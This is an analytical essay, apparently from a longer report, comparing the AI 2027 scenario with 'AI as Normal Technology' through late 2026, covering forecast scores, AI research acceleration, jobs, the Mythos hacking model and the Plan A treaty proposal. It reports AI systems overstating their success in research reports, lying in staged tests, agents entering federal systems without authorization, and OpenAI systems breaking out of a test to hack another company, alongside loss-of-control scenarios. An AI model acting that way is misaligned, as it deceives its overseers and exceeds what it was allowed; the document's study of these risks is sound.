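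The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a better test of whether agreement was enough, because it deals only with whistleblowers. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, six months before the joint statement. It was still pending 15 months after its introduction, when the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended laws of this kind (Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Disputes over state laws and the power to suspend models do not explain the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of a government that struggles to finish ordinary business explains it better, though Congress may have had other priorities.

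The experts also agreed less on the details. Most people at the CSET workshop favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about whether the law should require it and whether companies should inform the public or only the government. Some with government experience warned that companies already shared a lot informally and might share less if lawyers had to check every disclosure. Fist and Khan would require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but would let them choose whether to publish technical information about AI progress. The joint statement settles only some of these questions, so a legislator would have to settle the rest before writing a bill.

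Helen Toner, who leads CSET, called California's success a "crazy turnaround" after the bitter argument over the 2024 bill (*ChinaTalk's Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*). She said the governor's panel published a report and legislators then adopted its recommendations in a less controversial bill. In the bill's final weeks, legislators also made concessions to opponents by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, making the reports on internal use confidential and removing a requirement for independent audits that was due to start in 2030. At the federal level, external audits depend on the White House's voluntary accord.

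## How the two forecasts have fared by December 2026

AI 2027 is easier to check than "AI as Normal Technology" because it dates many of its predictions, while the essay dates few. By December 2026, AI had improved somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, though it was speeding up AI research. American jobs and productivity still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. The hardest tests of both accounts are still to come, because the intelligence explosion in AI 2027 begins only in 2027 and the changes described in the essay take decades.

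### Scoring the scenario

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside check, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The test was easy because the scenario had come out only four months before August.

The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 by how fast progress had been. A score of 100% means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 50% means that it was half as fast. They averaged the scores for categories such as revenue and benchmarks, and got about 65%. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven concerned computing power, and they thought those predictions deserved less weight. By August 2026, AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method.

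| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead among American companies was two months at most |
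| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China brings its AI companies together in one national effort by mid-2026 | The team saw no sign of this |

AI 2027 was more accurate about products. It predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, while coding agents would begin to transform programming. That July, OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip, but the company struggled to find users for it. By September, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year.

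The team was most wrong about public opinion. It had chosen a survey to measure how much people cared about AI, and the survey showed no increase, although the team thought AI had become much more prominent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had noted a similar weakness in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. They called its technical predictions eerily accurate but thought it had got the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded.

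A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The plot of AI 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the team itself estimated that this gain was only 17% of what it had predicted. Part of the shortfall came from the team lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. A team member replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but it is weak evidence about research.

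### How the team's dates moved

The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then sharply earlier in 2026. The table gives the team's median forecasts for two milestones, AGI and an automated coder. AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

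| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

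Larsen's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 between April and November 2025. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his dates later that year because of corrections to the timelines model and a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down.

The team then revised its views because of newer coding agents. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. Citing Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence, he reduced the task length to one year.

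By August the team preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was then 2, which put AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) at 1. He guessed that this contribution doubled every five months and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20, or a contribution of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. His actual median was six months earlier, partly because the doublings come faster in the full model as AI takes over more of the work.

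The starting value is very uncertain. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which may well be too high.

The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. That milestone is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The team had been careful to explain that its medians for AGI when AI 2027 was published were later than 2027. Its new medians were close to the end of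 that year.

Lifland's forecasts have changed too much to be a good basis for planning around any one year. His median date for AGI moved four years later over seven months, and a year after that he put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% or more. The forecast ranges are more useful than single dates. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All the recent forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can, so the forecasts would not be wrong if governments slowed AI down.

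### How much research AI can do

The November revision drew mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

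METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

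Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR also thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

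Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They put this five months ahead of AI 2027, but the scenario's multipliers suggest a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires a research multiplier of 2.4 (1.7 is the average of 1 and 2.4). OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be less than three months ahead. With METR's figure for all developers and the same 80%, the multiplier would be only about 1.6, which OpenBrain passes earlier in 2026.

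In February the team thought this speedup was the scenario's least accurate prediction, but by November it thought reality was ahead of the scenario's schedule. AI improved a great deal in between. But nobody can observe the speedup directly, and both scores depend on estimates that a new survey or a different benchmark could change substantially.

OpenAI has published figures on individual tasks. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, subtitled "The jagged frontier", tracks how much researchers use agents, how they divide their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce.

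In October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and if they handed over harder ones as the agents improved, the doubling understates the improvement. OpenAI expected research as a whole to speed up less than such measures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

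Agents did much worse when they had to find the idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their success in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

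In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since July. The design is still good because the agents could not have learned the answers in training and the judges knew the questions well.

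Preliminary results from P-Zero Research point the other way. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, on tasks whose answers a computer can verify. That condition may matter a lot. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI can manage programming tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests when the work is easy to check. On typical tasks inside AI companies, it can manage only tasks a half or a third as long as METR's.

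### Use, jobs and productivity

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would object that user counts do not show how far generative AI's share of American working hours has risen since the 2024 survey they cited, which put that share at 3.5% at most.

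AI's effect on output is still hard to see. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, growth at the low end of the range for the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Unemployment was 4.0% in November. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

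In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan welcomed similar figures as support for their argument about jobs. Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, had pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Growth has since risen above average, reaching an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), partly because of investment in AI. But building a data centre adds to output even if no one later uses it well, so this growth does not show that AI has made other industries more productive.

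Revenue is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. AI 2027 projected that the leading company would earn $55 billion a year by 2026, and its team says actual revenue has since risen above the scenario's path. Professional and amateur forecasters surveyed at the start of 2025 had expected the leading companies to earn only about half of what they did that year. Customers are finding uses for AI faster than most people predicted. Yet $55 billion is only about 0.2% of America's annual output, so revenue can grow very quickly for some time before it noticeably changes the national statistics.

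None of this contradicts AI 2027. In its scenario, the wider economy changes only after superintelligence arrives, so officials would be wrong to treat low unemployment before then as a refutation.

### Harm

Predictions about harm should be judged separately because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt AI. Their forecast of slow economic change does not imply that misuse will also be slow, and they rely on resilience to contain it.

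AI 2027 predicted that models in late 2025 would flatter their users and sometimes lie in staged tests, but would cause no incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may be a counterexample, but AI Futures Project left this undecided because users had prompted some of the behaviour. AI 2027 also predicted that models would give substantial help to would-be makers of biological weapons, and both OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their precautions against this in 2025.

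By 2026 AI agents were getting into systems without authorization, including those of two US federal agencies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can protect itself against skilled criminals and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The AI 2027 team doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that standard, since neither is secure against its own agents.

These incidents are far from the deliberate, long-term scheming of Agent-4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor can regard the incidents as failures of access control, which companies know how to fix. The AI 2027 team can answer that OpenBrain's troubles also began with small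 faults that seemed fixable.

### What became of the shared forecasts

The two teams' joint statement of November 2025 has held up unevenly. Its forecast that AI might beat the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on every test the leading companies then cited is on course. One of those tests was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines. The best score on the full exam was 8% in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

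The teams also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but about a year later Kokotajlo no longer believed this. In a November 2026 debate with the researcher Ege Erdil, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

In the Asterisk statement, both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". That forecast has already failed. In November 2026 alone, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers on the third day of a run (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026).

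OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof about multiplying large grids of numbers, a basic operation in computing. The number of steps required grows with the grid's width raised to some power. Many researchers expected the lowest possible power to be 2, but the proof shows that it is 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*.

The word "independently" is a weak defence of the forecast. People chose the problems and built the systems, but a mathematician who solves a problem that someone else posed has still discovered something. A better defence is that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run a clinical trial or wait for cells to grow. The forecast could still turn out right for biology or medicine, but it made no exception for mathematics.

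The remaining shared predictions are safer. Most people still have jobs, and both teams expected AI to keep making mistakes on tasks like booking a flight to Paris through the end of 2029. The AI 2027 team thinks such failures will probably disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will last much longer.

### Why both sides can claim the record

Both accounts predicted most of what happened in 2025 and 2026, so those events cannot favour either one. Both allow for rapid progress in the laboratory while ordinary life barely changes for some time.

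The research evidence also fits both forecasts. Agents that run experiments well but struggle to choose them resemble Agent-2 in AI 2027, the last step before coding becomes fully automatic. They also resemble the future Narayanan described, in which AI takes over every task that people can specify and leaves them the work in between.

Some of the evidence, however, does favor one forecast over the other. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. If METR is even roughly right that AI causes most of the acceleration at a leading company, that judgment now looks too confident, although people still set the priorities and no closed loop of self-improvement has appeared. The mathematical proofs also count against the idea that human performance is near the limit for most intellectual work. Narayanan and Kapoor named forecasting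 elections and persuading people to act against their interests as tasks with such a limit, but they didn't specify by when or by how much AI would have to outperform people to prove them wrong, so those predictions are difficult to score.

The plot of AI 2027 depends on one company pulling ahead, but the leading American companies have stayed within a couple of months of each other. A close race might make them more reckless, but it leaves less time for the pause that saves humanity in the slowdown ending. The evidence since the spring has moved towards AI 2027 on the automation of research. It hasn't weakened the economic argument in "AI as Normal Technology", and it provides little information about whether people can control systems much more capable than today's.

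### Indicators that could separate them

In their joint statement, the two teams promised to develop metrics that would show which future was coming before it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor have also joined attempts to identify the main points of disagreement, including one by the Golden Gate Institute for AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a yearly survey by AI Digest helps track an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to a surge in capability.

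The AI Futures Project watches research uplift, revenue, coding time horizons and harder benchmarks. Time horizons will be less useful because long tasks are expensive to test. Revenue can rise under either account. Growth in uplift is more informative, because the AI 2027 team expects AI's contribution to compound, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to limit it.

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to use the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to give early warnings of advances in AI agents' abilities. These warnings would test their own account more directly. They stress that the abilities the leaderboard would detect are necessary for transforming a field but may not be sufficient, and that they want to measure the present instead of predicting the future. Once agents pass a threshold in legal work, for example, anyone can measure how long law firms take to reorganise.

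| Indicator | Result favouring AI 2027 | Result favouring "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| AI's speedup of research | It keeps growing through 2027 without a matching rise in staff or computing power | It levels off because people and experiments cannot keep up |
| Open-ended research | Experts accept agents' answers to unpublished questions | Agents go on doing the engineering well and the research badly |
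| Hiring at AI companies | Companies find that human researchers no longer add anything | Companies keep competing for them |
| Time from a capability threshold to changed practice in a field | Months | Many years |

The first three indicators could yield results within a year or two, while the last may take a decade. They also test different claims. AI could automate AI research while law firms went on working as before, which would confirm the beginning of AI 2027 and, for a time, the essay's account of diffusion.

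Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts for 2027 differ enough to be worth checking. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a chance of about 20% and does not expect full automation until around 2040. If his predictions for 2027 prove right and companies still need their researchers at the end of that year, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the date, but Erdil's 20% would still be high enough to worry about.

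The most useful of these indicators, how fast AI is improving AI, is also the hardest for a government to observe. Benchmarks and unemployment figures are public, but a few companies hold the evidence for this indicator. METR got eleven weeks of access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic then decided what METR could publish.

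## The dispute over restricting powerful AI in 2026

The two teams' joint statement avoided the question of who should be allowed to have powerful AI, and in April 2026 Anthropic made that question urgent. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good.

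The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

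A private company had in effect adopted nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. People then argued about whether governments should adopt it too, and for how long.

### How large the jump in hacking ability was

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests, and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separately assessed the two steps an attacker has to complete, finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never intended.

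It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to measure skill at exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked alike partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

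The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

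Anthropic was therefore right about exploits but may have overstated the rest. If the trend continued, other models would reach Mythos's level in about seven months, so restricting it could delay wider access to those capabilities only briefly.

### Thompson's case for extraordinary rules

Thompson wrote in May that it is normal for a new technology to cause bubbles, create monopolies, destroy some jobs and set off contests between attack and defence, such as the one between locks and lockpicks. It is also normal, he wrote, for a period of accidents to come before effective safety rules, as in American coal mining. He thought AI's economic record fitted this pattern, but he was much less confident that its risks did. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI had a 60% chance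 of reaching the threshold of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

Thompson concluded that AI was abnormal. He argued that it differs even from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not expect. He could understand a government that considered AI normal and let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that considered it abnormal and stopped companies from selling products "on the grounds that they’re too dangerous".

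Mythos partly supports him. Its hacking ability came from general skill at coding and reasoning, so Anthropic got a dangerous ability along with a useful one. But models had been getting better at hacking for more than a year, so Mythos was surprising mainly because it arrived early.

### The reply from Kapoor and Narayanan

Kapoor and Narayanan answered the same month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They complained that Thompson had not said which restrictions he wanted, and proposed that any of three features makes an intervention extraordinary: it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be. They considered voluntary testing before release one of the less extraordinary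 measures, and thought it could give defenders useful time.

Kapoor and Narayanan compared lasting restrictions on AI with the control of nuclear weapons, which has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. That system works tolerably well because enriched uranium, which a bomb needs, is hard to obtain. They saw no such physical bottleneck in AI. The main techniques are well known, and open-weight models and paid access to commercial ones keep the public at most a few months behind the leading laboratories. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from the public for longer would have to restrict open-weight models, then commercial access, and then perhaps the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan asked advocates of restriction to say where they would stop.

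Their other precedent was encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The episode is a good example of officials misjudging a technology with both good and bad uses, but it is a weaker precedent for a model that can write cyberattacks, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it.

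The government soon took a step much like those they had warned about. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

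If that account is accurate, the order had all the features Kapoor and Narayanan had listed. Officials acted without a new law and before anyone had shown serious harm, and the burden fell on a company and its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. By October Anthropic was again offering a Mythos model, version 5.1, to security professionals it had vetted.

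Although Anthropic had a product to defend, it wanted a law that would let officials block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Someone who agrees with Thompson could take the same position and blame the June order on the lack of such a process. Kapoor and Narayanan would still object to giving officials this power, because they expect officials to use it more widely as models improve.

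### Whether defences can improve in time

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the likely targets. They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they propose stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. Even with a model's explanation, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

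"AI as Normal Technology" draws on the history of computer security. When viruses and worms first spread through the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In response, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and repaired it faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools have long been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders benefited because the tools were free to everyone.

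This comparison works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them, and Epoch AI found the clearest jump in exploiting them. It also doesn't show how long the improvements would take. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

Glasswing provides some evidence on speed. By 22 May its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, and expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws. It had reported 530 to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, about 2% of the expected total. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

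Those numbers were early, since maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and Anthropic had probably not counted every repair. Companies that owned their code fixed flaws much faster, using a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 in three weeks. Defences can evidently improve quickly where an organisation has paid engineers and controls its own software, but a small hospital usually has neither advantage.

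In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. But its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release, and knew of no developer that had. Fable 5 came out a week later, ending a nine-week period in which only selected defenders could use a model of this class.

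Kapoor and Narayanan say Washington neglects resilience because it requires too many people to cooperate. That explanation makes their proposal look even slower. They add that restrictions feel morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. If they are right, Washington will not secure the country's hospitals in a few months. Private companies did most of the rapid work in 2026, and Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient.

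Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restriction only postpones the same work. A discovery that made training much cheaper could make restriction ineffective at any time, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared. This is a strong argument against depending on restrictions for years, but a weak one against a delay of a few months that defenders use well. They accept that limiting access might help in the short run, so the two sides are closer on hacking than their general principles suggest.

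Kokotajlo still disagrees sharply with Kapoor and Narayanan about the greatest danger. In an August interview with Lawfare, he ranked loss of control first among the problems he associates with superintelligence, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs and terrorists with biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson mostly concerns the kind of danger Kokotajlo ranked last. Repairing software might slow down an AI that had escaped its developer, but it would not stop a company from building such an AI.

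### AI 2040 and Plan A

The AI 2027 team set out its own answer on 9 July 2026 in a second long scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and describes what would happen if governments followed the team's advice. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

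The recommended policy, Plan A, is one of five that American presidential candidates debate in the scenario.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety, while keeping its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slower, verified advance |
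| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

Plan A begins with advanced AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make. The two governments could therefore order these businesses to sell only to licensed customers, and each could send inspectors to check. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and would easily find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, says the team estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then go to data centres that both countries can audit. Alexander estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one or two years away.

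There would be two kinds of data centre. Those that answer users' questions would stay as private as they are now, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. New models could be trained only in the other kind, whose operators would log and publish everything. Kokotajlo thinks this would let outsiders see who was breaking the rules, help scientists study alignment, and allow companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders.

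The governments would also set a ceiling on AI's capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use millions of AI systems at that level, confined to guarded data centres, to work on alignment. This would hardly feel like a pause because the economy would still roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

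The team does not want to go slower than that because it expects the deal to weaken over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The team calculates that a government with 1.5% of its chips hidden could use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper every year, and eventually almost anyone could do it in secret.

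A collapse of the deal would be more dangerous than the race it replaced, because both countries would have built many more data centres in the meantime. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, and that a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, a climb to superintelligence that would have taken a year would take about five weeks.

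Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which built-in switches would let each government destroy the new data centres on both sides. If officials did not trust the switches, America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already argued that states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Plan A would make that sabotage easy, in the hope that neither government would need to use missiles.

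### Objections to Plan A, and its chances

The scenario deliberately has the United States make good choices while other countries follow their own interests. The team thinks China would agree because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that governments may refuse a deal even if they can verify it, and that Canada and Mongolia have wishes of their own. He also thinks that if data centres are easy to destroy, one side could be tempted to strike first or to act on a false alarm. Kokotajlo expects the switches to be a last resort, since using them would bring retaliation and crash the economy. Those consequences would be less of a deterrent to a frightened government than to a calm one.

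*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan for open research but calls the rest only half of a deal, because it explains at length how each side would monitor the other but gives no procedure for deciding what the two should allow. This gap is serious because the two sides would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the most troubling objection for a government unsure which account is right. Plan A would let computing power pile up, which could make possible an intelligence explosion that a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented. Someone who already considers catastrophe almost certain loses little by taking that risk. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about bottlenecks, a policy meant for the world of AI 2027 could create the central danger AI 2027 describes. Plan A would be safe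 in that case only if the switches worked.

Alexander sees less risk in being wrong. If AI is going to bring only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he writes, then "none of this really matters one way or the other". But there would still be large downsides if AI were a normal technology, because two governments would have spent years limiting what companies could train, and either could destroy infrastructure that both economies had come to depend on.

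Plan A may also come too late. Its team forecast in November that AI could well outperform top experts before 2028, so a deal in 2029 could come after the event it was meant to delay. Kokotajlo had already called 2030 a rather late date, and the team wants governments to act soon.

In August he also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He had come to think that strong domestic rules should come first, because they are easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also thought Richard Ngo might be right that the team's constant talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. Ngo would prefer to say that nobody wins a race to build something that can't be controlled.

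Even so, Kokotajlo had become slightly more hopeful, though he still thought his own plan, Plan A, was unlikely. According to figures his interviewer read out, he had raised his estimate of its chance from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. The change followed an incident in which OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and hacked another company.

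### Chips, licences and open weights

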